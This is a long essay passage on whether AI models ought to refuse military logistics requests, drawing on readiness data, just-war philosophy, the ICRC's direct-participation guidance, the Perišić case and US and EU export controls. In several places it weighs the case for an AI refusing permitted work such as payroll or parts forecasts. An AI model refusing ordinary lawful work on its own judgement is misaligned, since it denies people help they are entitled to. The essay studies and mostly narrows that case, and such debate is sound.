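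The Russian trucks heading for Kyiv were stuck in a traffic jam, and most of the people who might have planned around it learned about the invasion only a day in advance. Better routing might have helped in theory, since the road from the Russian depots was just over 100 miles long.

### What software has added so far

The jump from 70% to 77% was an assumption. The closest real evidence is about predictive maintenance, which means using sensors and data analysis to replace parts before they break. Two of the six test requests, the truck-parts forecast and the fighter maintenance schedule, closely resemble this work.

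The Pentagon told the US armed services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the services had made limited progress until recently and still didn't regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

The services reported gains where they had tried the method. After 18 months, the Marine Corps had cut the time its amphibious assault vehicles spent out of action by 32% and raised their availability by 6%. A 6% rise would take the invented truck fleet from 1,400 tonnes to 1,484. The Army credited the method with preventing four serious aircraft accidents. The Army also moved 5,324 hours of maintenance work on Black Hawk helicopters to higher priorities over six years. This is an example of fungibility, but it amounts to fewer than 900 hours a year, or about half of one mechanic's job.

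These are the services' own figures, which GAO reported. Army officials told GAO they had no specific measure and too little historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. As of January 2026, the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations, and six of the seven still open were about measuring or monitoring results.

Predictive maintenance also depends on spare parts, which software can't supply. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spare parts to support it on the KC-135, a refuelling aircraft. If the software correctly predicts that a pump will fail but there is no replacement, the aircraft will still be grounded. Predictive maintenance can even worsen shortages at first, because units ask for new parts before the old ones wear out.

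US military aircraft readiness has fallen in recent years, even as the services expanded predictive maintenance. The usual measure is the mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can fly at least one of its assigned missions. The US Air Force's average fell from 71.24% in fiscal 2022 to 67.15% in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. GAO (2026) reported that the rate for the F-35, the newest American fighter, fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal 2021 and 2025.

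In 2023 the F-35 programme office began a drive to raise the aircraft's readiness rate by 10% within about a year, but the rate rose by only 2.6%, Defense One (2024) reported. The Pentagon has also paid the aircraft's contractor hundreds of millions of dollars in readiness incentives, which GAO found ineffective. The office now aims for a rate of 80% by 2030 and expects sustainment to cost $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal 2031. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that about $11.5 billion of this covers the gap between what the services had budgeted and what it costs to keep the aircraft running.

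The software may still be useful. Defense-Aerospace's *Meink Orders Shift of Maintenance Effort to High-Priority Fleets* notes that the average age of Air Force aircraft rose from about 17 years in 1994 to just under 32 in 2024. Readiness might have fallen further without better forecasting. Fleet averages also probably understate what an air force can send to war, because it can concentrate its parts and mechanics on the aircraft it most wants to fly. But the figures suggest that ageing aircraft and missing parts can easily outweigh any benefit from a scheduling tool.

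GAO's evidence on predictive maintenance predates the Pentagon's access to models like ChatGPT. These models can write forecasting software as well as use it, so the evidence may understate what they can add. The success stories from GenAI.mil are more recent, but they measure staff time and don't show, for instance, whether Navy Recruiting Command's database helped it recruit anyone it would otherwise have missed.

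A defender of refusal can reply that we should measure the combined effect of all the help a developer withdraws, rather than the effect of one tool, because a model trained to refuse logistics work refuses it at every depot and pay office at once. This is a good reply, and the combined effect could be considerable. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users saved half an hour a day, the Pentagon would gain 250,000 hours a day, the work of about 31,000 people, or about 1% of its 3 million personnel. The half hour is a guess, but the case for refusal needs an estimate of this kind, minus whatever help another supplier's model would provide anyway. The stalled column outside Kyiv can't replace that estimate, because it shows what happens when supply fails altogether.

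## When supporting an army counts as taking part in its violence

Even where supplying an army better leads to more deaths, the argument from logistics still depends on its second premise, that anyone who knowingly helped supply the army shares responsibility for those deaths.

Philosophers have argued for decades about when supporting an army counts as taking part in its violence, mostly while asking whom soldiers may kill. If a factory worker who supplies an army takes part in its violence, perhaps the enemy may bomb the worker. Being bombed is far worse than being refused help with a spreadsheet, so the philosophers' answers need some adapting before they can be applied to AI refusals.

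### What soldiers need to fight and what they need to live

The best-known test comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) treats people as fair targets only if they are "engaged in harming us".

1. People lose their right not to be attacked when they engage in harming others.
2. Soldiers do this, and so do civilians who make what soldiers need to fight, such as workers in a tank factory, at least while they are at work.
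3. Civilians who make what soldiers need to live, such as food, are meeting needs that soldiers share with everyone else.
4. So the enemy may attack the tank workers but not the people who can the army's beef.

Walzer knows that a starving army can't fight. His point is that weapons make a group of people an army, whereas eating doesn't.

He applied the same idea to infrastructure in a magazine article that Theopolis Institute's *Fruit Trees* (2006) quotes. He wrote that bridges that carry supplies to an army in the field are easy to justify as targets, but power and water are "very much like food", because soldiers and civilians both need them.

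Payroll falls on the "live" side of this line, since soldiers need wages as other workers do. Ammunition routes and the fighter maintenance schedule fall on the "fight" side, and the shared network falls on both sides. The truck-parts forecast is harder to classify because the same truck carries food and ammunition, though an army supply truck on its way to the front looks more like Walzer's bridge than his power station.

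Cécile Fabre, another political philosopher, thinks Walzer draws the line in the wrong place. In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Fabre (2009) considers workers who provide the material resources an army couldn't fight without, including not only weapons and transport but also food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care.

1. Soldiers can't kill without weapons, and they can't kill without food and shelter either.
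2. The worker who makes a rifle doesn't fire it. Rifle-makers and caterers both contribute to a death only through what a soldier later does.
3. If contributing in this way makes the rifle-maker a participant, it makes the caterer one too.
4. So the difference between fighting and living can't explain why one of them loses protection and the other keeps it.

According to Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, Fabre holds that civilians who contribute to a war, such as caterers, are immune from intentional attack, but for reasons that depend on how wars happen to go. Most wars have both just and unjust aims, and civilians usually can't know which of them their work promotes.

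Fabre's challenge helps the argument from logistics by removing the most natural excuse for payroll work. But Fabre's list also includes medical care, and a surgeon who sends a soldier back to the front has knowingly added to the army's force. Hardly anyone thinks surgeons should refuse to treat soldiers, so either surgeons have a special excuse, or knowingly adding to an army's force isn't enough to make someone's help wrong.

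### Responsibility for an unjust threat

Jeff McMahan, the leading critic of Walzer's theory, argues that contribution matters only when the threat is unjust. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* (McMahan 2006) starts from Walzer's own example of a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun. The robber can't plead self-defence, even though the guard was a threat. So people don't lose their right not to be attacked just by posing a threat.

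McMahan then uses a science-fiction case to distinguish posing a threat from being responsible for it. A villain kidnaps a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down. By the time she finds you, the villain is bedridden, on a battery-powered respirator, and can't call her off. You can survive by killing her, or by taking the respirator's battery for your getaway car, which would kill the villain. McMahan thinks that if you kill either, it must be the villain, who no longer threatens anyone but is solely responsible for the threat the woman poses.

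On this view, people in war are liable to attack, meaning that an attack would not wrong them, if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat or for some other wrong that justifies going to war. Soldiers who resist an aggressor are therefore not liable, but some civilians are. McMahan's example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala in 1954. They were at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out.

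Responsibility comes in degrees, and the harm done to a person has to be in proportion to their responsibility. McMahan thinks most civilians bear so little that killing them would be wildly disproportionate. Voters and taxpayers might be morally liable to the effects of some economic sanctions, but not to being bombed.

McMahan's account changes the argument from logistics a good deal, because it replaces "harm" with "unjust harm". In the spring of 2022, a Russian depot and a Ukrainian depot might both have wanted the same forecast of brake pads. If the invasion was unjust, as most people outside Russia think, the forecast would contribute to a wrong at the Russian depot and to resisting that wrong at the Ukrainian one, even though the mathematics is identical.

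### How small a contribution still counts

McMahan's view is hard to apply to soldiers who contribute very little to the threat their army poses. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, points out that a large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft and about ten main weapons. Most of the crew cook, repair things or keep the ship running. Each adds a little to the overall threat, much as a taxpayer or the maths teacher of a future gunner does. If contributions that small make the cook liable, they make a large part of the civilian population liable too. If they don't, many soldiers are innocent, and it becomes nearly impossible to fight a just war without killing innocent people on purpose.

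The case for refusal faces a milder version of this problem. If any knowing contribution is too much, a model in a country at war should refuse to help with tax returns, since everyone knows that taxes pay for the army. It should perhaps also refuse to teach trigonometry to cadets. If small contributions don't count, help with army payroll and brake pads may not count either.

Bazargan reports McMahan's reply that taxes serve many worthy aims, which justify paying them. An army's payroll serves the army, so one can object to helping with it without objecting to helping with tax returns. But this difference in purpose doesn't show that an hour's work on a payroll database contributes enough to matter.

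Another way to limit responsibility is to put most of it on whoever acts last. Kelly's *The Dissipation of Liability* describes the view of the philosopher David Rodin, who gives the example of a cutler who made the knife that somebody else uses in an attack. Most people don't think the victim may kill the cutler, even if nothing else would stop the attack. Rodin argues that this is because defensive force should normally fall on the person whose choice comes closest to the harm. An AI model that forecasts the need for truck parts resembles the cutler, with a mechanic, a driver, an officer and a gunner between it and any death.

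Helen Frowe, another philosopher of war, objects with the case of a corrupt minister whose fraud forces a prison to release a dangerous criminal. The minister knows this will endanger the public. When the criminal attacks someone, it seems odd to excuse the minister because the criminal acted last. Rodin also makes an exception for institutions, where a strong shared intention can make anyone in an army's chain of command a fair target. An outside supplier isn't in that chain, but Frowe's example suggests that this is a weak excuse for someone who could foresee the harm.

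### Grading complicity

The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a finer scale, and theirs is about blame, which is closer to what the case for refusal needs. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, define complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. How much blame it deserves depends on four things:

blame for complicity = function of (badness of the wrong, responsibility for the contributing act, extent of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)

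A helper is responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, both that the act could contribute and that what it contributed to was wrong. If any of these conditions is missing altogether, the helper bears no blame. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose increases the blame but isn't necessary for it, so "we only sold them the software" is not a complete defence. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, lists factors that determine the extent of a contribution, including how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the helper had a part in the planning.

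*The truck-parts forecast* scores low on nearly every factor. The depot probably has older software that does the job passably, so the model's help isn't central. Several people's decisions come between the forecast and any violence. The model has information that the customer is an army, but usually not about what the trucks will carry, and the only purpose it shares with the army is keeping the trucks running. If the army is fighting an unjust war and the developer knows this, a little blame remains.

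*The ammunition routes* score high. The guns can't fire until the shells arrive, little time or distance separates delivery from use, and nobody can call a shell back. The cargo's purpose is clear, and the helper shares at least the gunners' narrow aim of getting shells to them in time. This is serious complicity if the war is unjust. If the war is just and fought within the rules, the helper bears no blame, however central the help was, because there is no wrong to be complicit in.

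*The conscript call-up system* could contribute to two wrongs, the fighting itself and forcing people to fight. A list of names contributes only remotely to the fighting, but the software is central to forcing people to fight because it picks the names and flags those who stay away. Plenty of decent states conscript people, and many people would say those states do no wrong by it. But Lazar notes that Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf wars. In a state like that, a program that reports who failed to appear contributes to the wrong about as directly as software can.

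Some philosophers doubt that one person can contribute more than another to causing a harm. "Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees", a 2020 post by Carolina Sartorio on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, questions grading liability by the extent of a person's causal contribution. If Sartorio is right, payroll isn't a smaller cause of a death than ammunition. The two might still differ in the contributor's knowledge and purpose and in closeness to the death, so most of the ranking would hold on those grounds.

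The fact that an army could have got the same help elsewhere doesn't settle whether the supplier took part in its violence. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper about services for drug users, describes the philosopher Gregory Mellema's view that supplying a key ingredient of a harm makes the supplier complicit even if the recipient had another source. On this view, someone who sells a gun to a murderer isn't excused because the shop next door would have sold one too. The existence of another source does affect how much good a refusal would do.

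All these accounts were written for human helpers. McMahan's kind of responsibility requires a capacity for autonomous deliberation, and whether current models have one is an open question. If they don't, the model bears no blame on Lepora and Goodin's scale, and the responsibility belongs to people, including those who trained it and sold it to the army. But a developer decides long before any particular request arrives. It knows that the Pentagon is a customer, but not that someone at a certain depot will ask about ammunition on a certain night. Training a model to refuse is one of the few ways a developer can act on details that will be available only to the model.

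### Direct participation in hostilities

Lawyers have a more precise test for taking part in violence. The law of war protects civilians from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a "direct part in hostilities". The treaties don't define the phrase. Melzer (2009) set out a definition for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, after five years of meetings with experts. The guidance is influential but doesn't bind states. An act counts as direct participation under the guidance only if it meets all three criteria.

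1. *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to damage a warring party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
2. *Direct causation.* The act brings about that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does.
3. *Belligerent nexus.* The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

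Most logistics fails the test of direct causation. The ICRC excludes work that merely builds up or maintains an army's capacity to do harm, such as supplying fuel, electricity and financial services, making weapons, and transporting them in the ordinary way. It also excludes recruiting and training soldiers, unless the recruits are meant for a particular attack already planned. Some of the experts disagreed about recruitment.

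The guidance also doesn't treat work as part of the fighting just because armies can't fight without it. Food for troops may be indispensable, but providing it still counts as indirect, even when a cook prepares it next to the battle. One of several lookouts in an ambush takes a direct part, although the ambush might have worked just as well without him. So truck maintenance isn't participation merely because an army would stop within days without its trucks.

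According to the ICRC, a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front is "almost certainly" taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone, is not. The truck is a lawful target on both journeys, but on the trip to the port, an attacker must count the driver's likely death as a civilian death when judging whether the attack is proportionate.

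A civilian contractor doing the work in the six test requests would mostly keep protection from attack. Payroll, truck parts, call-up notices, general server patching and routine aircraft maintenance all maintain the army's general capacity, though preparing a particular jet for tonight's raid might be integral to that raid. A contractor who plans tonight's ammunition run to guns in action probably takes a direct part in hostilities, since the ICRC treats the driver as doing so and planning the route is part of the same operation. Planning next month's shipments between depots would not count as direct participation.

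### Objections from military lawyers

Several military lawyers think this definition is too narrow. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer who took part in the ICRC's meetings, published the best-known criticism in 2010. He accepts the general structure of the three criteria but disputes their content.

Schmitt objects that the threshold covers only harm to the enemy. Schmitt would also count acts that strengthen one's own side, because in war one side's gain is usually the other's loss. This matters for logistics, which nearly always works by strengthening one's own side. Schmitt also finds the "one causal step" requirement too strict. The ICRC says that someone who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop causes harm only indirectly, unlike the person who plants it, and Schmitt thinks soldiers can't be expected to accept that. The experts disagreed about how to classify bomb-makers.

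The Defense Department never adopted the ICRC's test. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts that test with the department's *Law of War Manual*, which weighs the circumstances of each case. The manual counts acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations as taking part in hostilities. That phrase alone could cover a good logistics planner, but the manual excludes the general support that civilians give a war effort, such as buying war bonds. It gives delivering ammunition to the front lines as an example of supply work that does count.

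The disagreement is smaller over office work than over making bombs. Schmitt doesn't want to treat workers in ordinary munitions factories as fighters, and if they keep their protection from attack, it is hard to see how a payroll programmer would lose it. Someone who forecasts the need for truck parts is less certain to keep that protection under the Pentagon's wording, particularly if the forecast keeps a fleet moving during an offensive.

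### Objects that sustain a war

Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a separate rule for objects, which are lawful targets if they make an effective contribution to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage. An army's trucks, depots and command networks usually qualify.

The dispute is about things that pay for a war. The United States reads "military action" broadly, to cover objects that sustain a war as well as those used to fight it. Its lawyers' favourite precedent is the destruction of Confederate cotton in the American Civil War, because cotton exports paid for the South's weapons. The US used similar reasoning when it bombed the Islamic State group's oil business in Syria. Before one strike on tanker trucks in November 2015, American aircraft dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run.

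The ICRC and many states reject this reading. Almost any profitable industry pays taxes, so if armies may attack anything that helps fund the war, most of the economy could become a target. Defenders of the American view reply that an attack must still offer a definite military advantage, and that oil which directly funds an armed group is very different from a shoe factory. That is reasonable for the oil trucks, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever chooses the targets.

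On either reading, a commercial data centre that runs an army's supply system could become a lawful target through that use if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. This risk gives AI companies a practical reason to be careful about where they host military work, but it has no bearing on whether the work is wrong.

### Aiding a wrongful act

The law on assistance is closer to the moral question because it covers responsibility for helping with someone else's act. For states, the main rule is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the help must contribute significantly to the act, though it needn't be essential,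 and that the aiding state must intend to facilitate the act. Lawyers disagree about the intent requirement because the article mentions only knowledge.

Article 16 requires a particular wrongful act, so a government that supplies an ally with maintenance software doesn't become responsible for everything the ally's army does. If it keeps the ally's bombers flying while knowing that they are bombing hospitals, it is much more likely to be responsible under the article.

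Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers individuals who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The threshold is lower for someone who contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. That person can be guilty if they contribute intentionally and know that the group intends the crime. The court can try only human beings, so it could try an executive but not a company or a model. For the crime of aggression, the article applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. A clerk who supplies an illegal invasion therefore doesn't commit aggression, even if McMahan would consider the clerk morally responsible.

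The case of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army's general staff in the 1990s, is the closest courts have come to judging logistics and payroll. His army sent the Bosnian Serb forces ammunition, fuel and spare parts, and paid many of their officers' salaries. In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 27 years, largely for aiding and abetting crimes at Sarajevo and Srebrenica. In 2013 its appeals judges acquitted him because the aid went to the general war effort and he had not specifically directed it towards crimes. Less than a year later, a different appeals bench at the same tribunal rejected the requirement of specific direction.

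That reversal leaves the law less settled than either side of the AI debate might like. The trial judges treated spare parts and salaries as help that can make a person guilty of war crimes. But the case concerned a man who gave vast support to an army that was committing atrocities, and the trial judges found that he knew about them. The case does not support the idea that ordinary supply work for any army amounts to aiding its crimes.

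### Who may be attacked and who may be helped

The rules on targets don't by themselves settle whether a model may help with military work, because people can lose protection from attack without sharing blame for the violence, and vice versa. A civilian payroll clerk keeps that protection, but it doesn't follow that payroll isn't part of the violence, or that a model may help with it.

Bazargan notes that army cooks, clerks and musicians are lawful targets at almost any time because they belong to the armed forces, though many of them threaten nobody. The ICRC says that even civilians forced by an army to take part in hostilities, and children too young to enlist legally, may lose their protection from attack while they do so. Nobody would blame the children, whereas a propagandist or lobbyist who talks a country into an unjust war may be more to blame than most of the soldiers, yet usually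 keeps legal protection throughout.

The legal and moral tests differ because they serve different purposes. Soldiers use the targeting rules to decide whom it is lawful to kill, when they may have only seconds and know nothing about the other person's motives. The rules therefore have to be narrow. The ICRC rejected "materially facilitating harm" as a standard because it would strip protection from large parts of the population. The rules also have to be the same for both sides, since nearly every army believes in its cause. McMahan accepts this, and for such reasons keeps the laws of war separate from what he calls the "deep morality" of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war similarly separates what a person ought to do from what the laws should be, given how people are likely to behave.

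A decision about whom to help doesn't need such a narrow rule. Refusing to forecast demand for brake pads kills nobody directly, so a much weaker link to violence might justify refusing. McMahan similarly thinks taxpayers might be liable to sanctions but not to bombing. A defender of refusal can therefore accept everything the ICRC says about logistics and still object to doing logistics work.

Support also isn't wrong just because the law counts it as part of the fighting. A civilian who drives shells to an artillery battery defending her own town against an invader is a lawful target, but she may also be doing something admirable. Her legal status doesn't show that anyone should have refused to plan her route.

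The moral arguments support a narrower premise than the argument from logistics uses: knowingly adding to an army's force is wrong when the force is unjust and the helper could have known it, and it is worse the more the help contributes. On this premise, a model has some reason to refuse to run an aggressor's payroll, but no reason of this kind to refuse to plan a lawful defender's ammunition routes. Under the AI companies' weapons rules, which sort requests by task, the ammunition work would tend to count as the harder case whichever army asked for it.

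## How export law separates military from civilian software

Under export law, whether a company may help an army depends on both the task and the army. Governments use these laws to keep goods, software and know-how from forces they see as a threat. They also try not to restrict most trade in *dual-use* products, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials look at what an item is, what it will ultimately be used for (its *end use*) and who will use it (its *end user*).

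Export laws cover only help that goes to foreigners. An American company that helps a US Army depot exports nothing, so these laws have little bearing on GenAI.mil. But they contain some of the most detailed rules governments have for deciding when ordinary software becomes military help. Their purpose differs from that of the argument from logistics. A government refuses a licence because it thinks the sale would strengthen an opponent or damage its foreign policy, whether or not it thinks the seller would share the blame for any deaths.

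### What the item is

Most Western control lists are based on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members aren't bound by a treaty and decide for themselves which licences to grant. The arrangement has one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods and technologies. The munitions list includes software specially designed or modified to operate or maintain listed military equipment. A custom program for maintaining one type of fighter can therefore count as a munition, while the spreadsheet program on the same mechanic's computer doesn't. The dual-use list leaves out most software that anyone can buy in a shop or download freely.

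The US divides export control between two departments. The State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to weapons and other "defense articles" on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to dual-use items and to less sensitive military ones, such as unarmoured army trucks. Commerce puts the items that concern it most on the Commerce Control List. Everything else under the EAR is classed as EAR99, which would normally include a plain payroll program.

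Many entries on both US lists cover parts and software that are "specially designed" for a listed item. The definition has two steps. The first is very broad and takes in any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. The second takes ordinary things out again, including:

- screws, washers, springs, wire and similar hardware, whatever their shape;
- parts and software that match, in function, performance and fit, something in an unlisted product that is already in production;
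- parts and software that the maker developed for both listed and unlisted products, if records from the time show this.

A brake pad for an army truck is "specially designed" if the maker developed it for that truck alone, but not if civilian lorries use an equivalent pad. The Commerce list includes brake pads for military vehicles, though under much lighter controls than armour. The exclusion for equivalent parts resembles the supermarket test for a mundane request, but it is harder to cheat because the exporter has to point to a real civilian product and can't just leave out details.

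AI models may make this test harder to apply to software. An air force that once bought the same scheduling program as an airline can now use a model to write one specifically for its own fighters. The request is as ordinary as before, but the resulting program may be specially designed for a weapon.

Officials can relax the item test and keep the tests for use and user. In August 2026 the Commerce Department removed some controls on drones that can fly for less than three hours, and on certain specially designed parts that give no significant military capability. It kept the controls on military uses and users of those drones.

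### When help becomes a "defense service"

The munitions rules also cover help that involves no sale of goods. In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a proposal to revise the definition of "defense service", the State Department explained that the term includes helping a foreigner design, produce, repair, maintain, operate or use a defense article. It also includes training foreign forces and giving a foreigner controlled technical data.

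An engineer who explains over the telephone how to fix a foreign air force's fighter is therefore performing a defense service, and this can be true even if everything the engineer explains is already public. This is awkward for AI companies because much of the aircraft repair advice a model can give comes from public text. But it is unclear whether a company furnishes assistance in this sense when its model answers a stranger, because officials wrote the definition with human advisers in mind.

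The definition of a defense service clearly includes maintenance. In an August 2026 rule on aircraft with certain protective equipment, the State Department again described helping a foreigner to maintain, repair or operate a listed aircraft as a defense service. Repairing an army's payroll database isn't one, since the database is not a defense article and the repair isn't military training. Forecasting the need for truck filters probably isn't one either, as long as the trucks are the unarmoured kind that Commerce controls.

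### Military uses and military users

The main US rule on military customers is section 744.21 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (2024). It covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that an item is "intended, entirely or in part" for a military end use in one of these countries or for one of their military end users. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by choosing not to check. Because of the words "in part", a server on something like the shared network wouldn't be exempt if it ran targeting software alongside email and payroll.

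Building an item into military equipment is a military end use. The term also covers anything that "supports or contributes to" operating, maintaining or repairing such equipment. The item needn't serve a weapons function, so a program that schedules repairs to military trucks qualifies.

Military end users include the armed services, the national guard, the national police, government intelligence organisations and anyone whose work is intended to support military end uses. An army's pay office is a military end user because it is part of the army. A private workshop that repairs the army's trucks is also one, because it maintains equipment. A private firm that runs the army's payroll probably isn't, because its work doesn't involve building or maintaining equipment.

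The rule is much stricter for some armies than for others. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item under the EAR, and officials refuse all applications as a matter of policy, except those for ordinary food and medicine, which they consider case by case. For China and the other four countries, it covers only items on a special list, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The exception for food and medicine resembles Walzer's distinction between what soldiers need to fight and what they need to live, but it doesn't cover payroll.

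The European Union (2021) adopted a narrower rule in Regulation 2021/821. Article 4 is a *catch-all control*, meaning it covers items that are not on any control list when their end use or end user is of concern. Its military part applies only if the country buying or receiving the items is under an arms embargo. Exporters need a licence if the authorities tell them that the items may be for a military end use. Exporters who already know this must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require one.

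Article 4 covers three military uses: building an item into military equipment, using unfinished products in an arms factory, and using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, produce or maintain military items. Maintenance therefore counts only when the export is production, test or analytical equipment. A test bench for jet engines clearly qualifies, but a program that schedules inspections around mechanics' shifts probably doesn't, unless "analytical equipment" includes software that analyses a rota.

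Article 4 also doesn't apply just because the user is a military, so it doesn't cover payroll software even for an embargoed army. Technical assistance for military use in an embargoed country can also need authorisation, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary. The regulation counts advice by telephone or over the internet as technical assistance, but the assistance has to be for one of the same three military uses.

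| | US section 744.21 | EU Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Seven named countries | Any country under an arms embargo |
| Maintenance | Any covered item that supports or contributes to it | Only production, test or analytical equipment |
| An army's office work | Covered for Russia and Belarus, and for the other five if the item is on the special list | Not covered |

### The proposal on military-support users

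In July 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a separate legal category for those who support armies. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) defines a "military-support end user" as anyone "whose actions or functions support 'military end uses'". The current rule already treats such people as military end users if their work is "intended" to support those uses. The proposal would drop the word "intended" and move them to a separate section. The bureau explained that exporters had sent it many questions about whether its rules covered people who assist armies.

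The "military-support end user" category is narrower than its name suggests, because "military end uses" still means building, operating and maintaining military equipment. It covers a company that overhauls an army's trucks but not one that runs the army's payroll or canteen. A sale to an embargoed army would need a licence for any item under the EAR, while a sale to a support company would need one only for items on the Commerce Control List. The closest legal precedent for treating support as a concern in itself therefore controls it less strictly than the army's own purchases, a difference that the argument from logistics does not justify.

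Other parts of the proposal cover more office work. Americans would need permission to perform any service they know may assist the armed forces of a country under a US arms embargo. One example the bureau gives is basic repair of ordinary items owned by such a force. It excludes administrative services, such as clerical work, translation and arranging office space.

Payroll work could fall on either side of that exclusion. Keeping pay records is clerical, but repairing a payroll database is also repairing an item the army owns. Under a separate provision of the proposal, Americans would need permission to provide certain foreign intelligence agencies with IT services for "ordinary business activities". The bureau evidently doesn't regard IT work as administrative, so the repair would probably need a licence.

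Routine work by shipping lines and other common carriers would be exempt, even when they carry goods for an embargoed army, unless the goods are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Transport for those weapons has been controlled since 1991, and the bureau wanted to keep it that way. Officials thus regulate more distant help when the possible harm is worse. The third premise of the argument from logistics doesn't account for this gradation, because it uses a single threshold of "serious harm".

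The State Department published a separate proposal on the same day. It would add "military assistance" to the list of defense services, meaning help with organising or forming a force, with planning, leading or evaluating its operations, or with improving its capabilities through advice and training. The department included logistical support in operations. It argued that some such assistance can cause as much regional instability as supplying a weapon, or more. A government that sells many weapons was therefore making an argument close to the argument from logistics.

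But the State Department then exempted medical, financial, legal, scheduling and administrative services. The payroll work would be exempt as a financial or administrative service, but planning ammunition routes for a foreign army in combat would almost certainly need permission. The conscript call-up system is hard to classify because choosing who joins an army is part of forming it, while sending out notices and recording who turns up is administration.

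Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025) reports that defence companies and industry groups objected that the State Department's proposal was unclear and too broad, and would make slow licensing even slower. The department had predicted few extra licence applications. The complaint about clarity seems fair, at least for logistics, because a timetable for moving a brigade is both scheduling, which would be exempt, and logistical support, which wouldn't be.

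Neither proposal has become law. Commerce had planned to act on its part by August 2025, according to *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, still lists it as a proposed rule that Commerce expects to issue within a year. The State Department had planned to finish its part in December 2025. Its 2026 agenda, summarised in the firm's *Imports, Exports Among Topics of Upcoming Trade-Related Rules*, doesn't name the new definition but includes a plan to give defense services separate paragraphs in the munitions list. So the precedent shows what US officials considered in 2024 and have been slow to adopt.

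### Three requests from two armies

Suppose an American company receives the payroll, truck-parts and fighter requests first from the British forces and then from the Russian forces. Suppose also that its help counts as an export or a service under current rules, which is not certain for AI.

| Request | British forces | Russian forces |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll database | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the user; refusal almost certain |
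| Truck-parts forecast | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the use and the user; refusal almost certain |
| Fighter maintenance schedule | Defense service, so a licence or an exemption is needed | Defense service; refusal as a matter of policy |

A US company can send payroll software to the British army without a licence, because the software is EAR99 and Britain isn't one of the seven countries in the military rule. Sending the same software to the Russian army needs a licence, which officials will refuse. The US won't arm the Chinese army either, but an ordinary payroll program for it would usually need no licence under section 744.21, because the program isn't on the special list for China. Commerce could still require one by writing to the company.

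*Truck parts.* The British request again needs no licence. Commerce has dropped its licence requirements for most exports to Britain under a rule it first issued in April 2024. The Russian forecast would fall under the military rule for two reasons: the depot belongs to the army, and the forecast helps maintain military trucks. If a private Russian workshop had asked instead, the rule would still apply because of the maintenance. It would apply even if the company didn't know whether the trucks carried bread or shells, the fact that matters most in Walzer's account.

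*Fighter maintenance* is the only one of the three that the US regulates even for a close ally. A bare shift rota for mechanics might not count as help with maintenance, but a schedule that determines which inspections each aircraft needs very likely does. The State Department's proposed exemption for scheduling wouldn't change this, because it applies to the new category of military assistance, not to work on defense articles.

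For a long time, allies had little relief from this rule. *Does the Proposed New ITAR Definition of 'Defense Services' Catch More Than it Releases*, a 2024 commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia as very narrow. But in December 2025 the State Department completed a rule easing defence trade with Britain and Australia. National government departments in both countries now count as authorised users, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The exemption doesn't cover a list of especially sensitive technology, so work on a stealth fighter might still need a licence.

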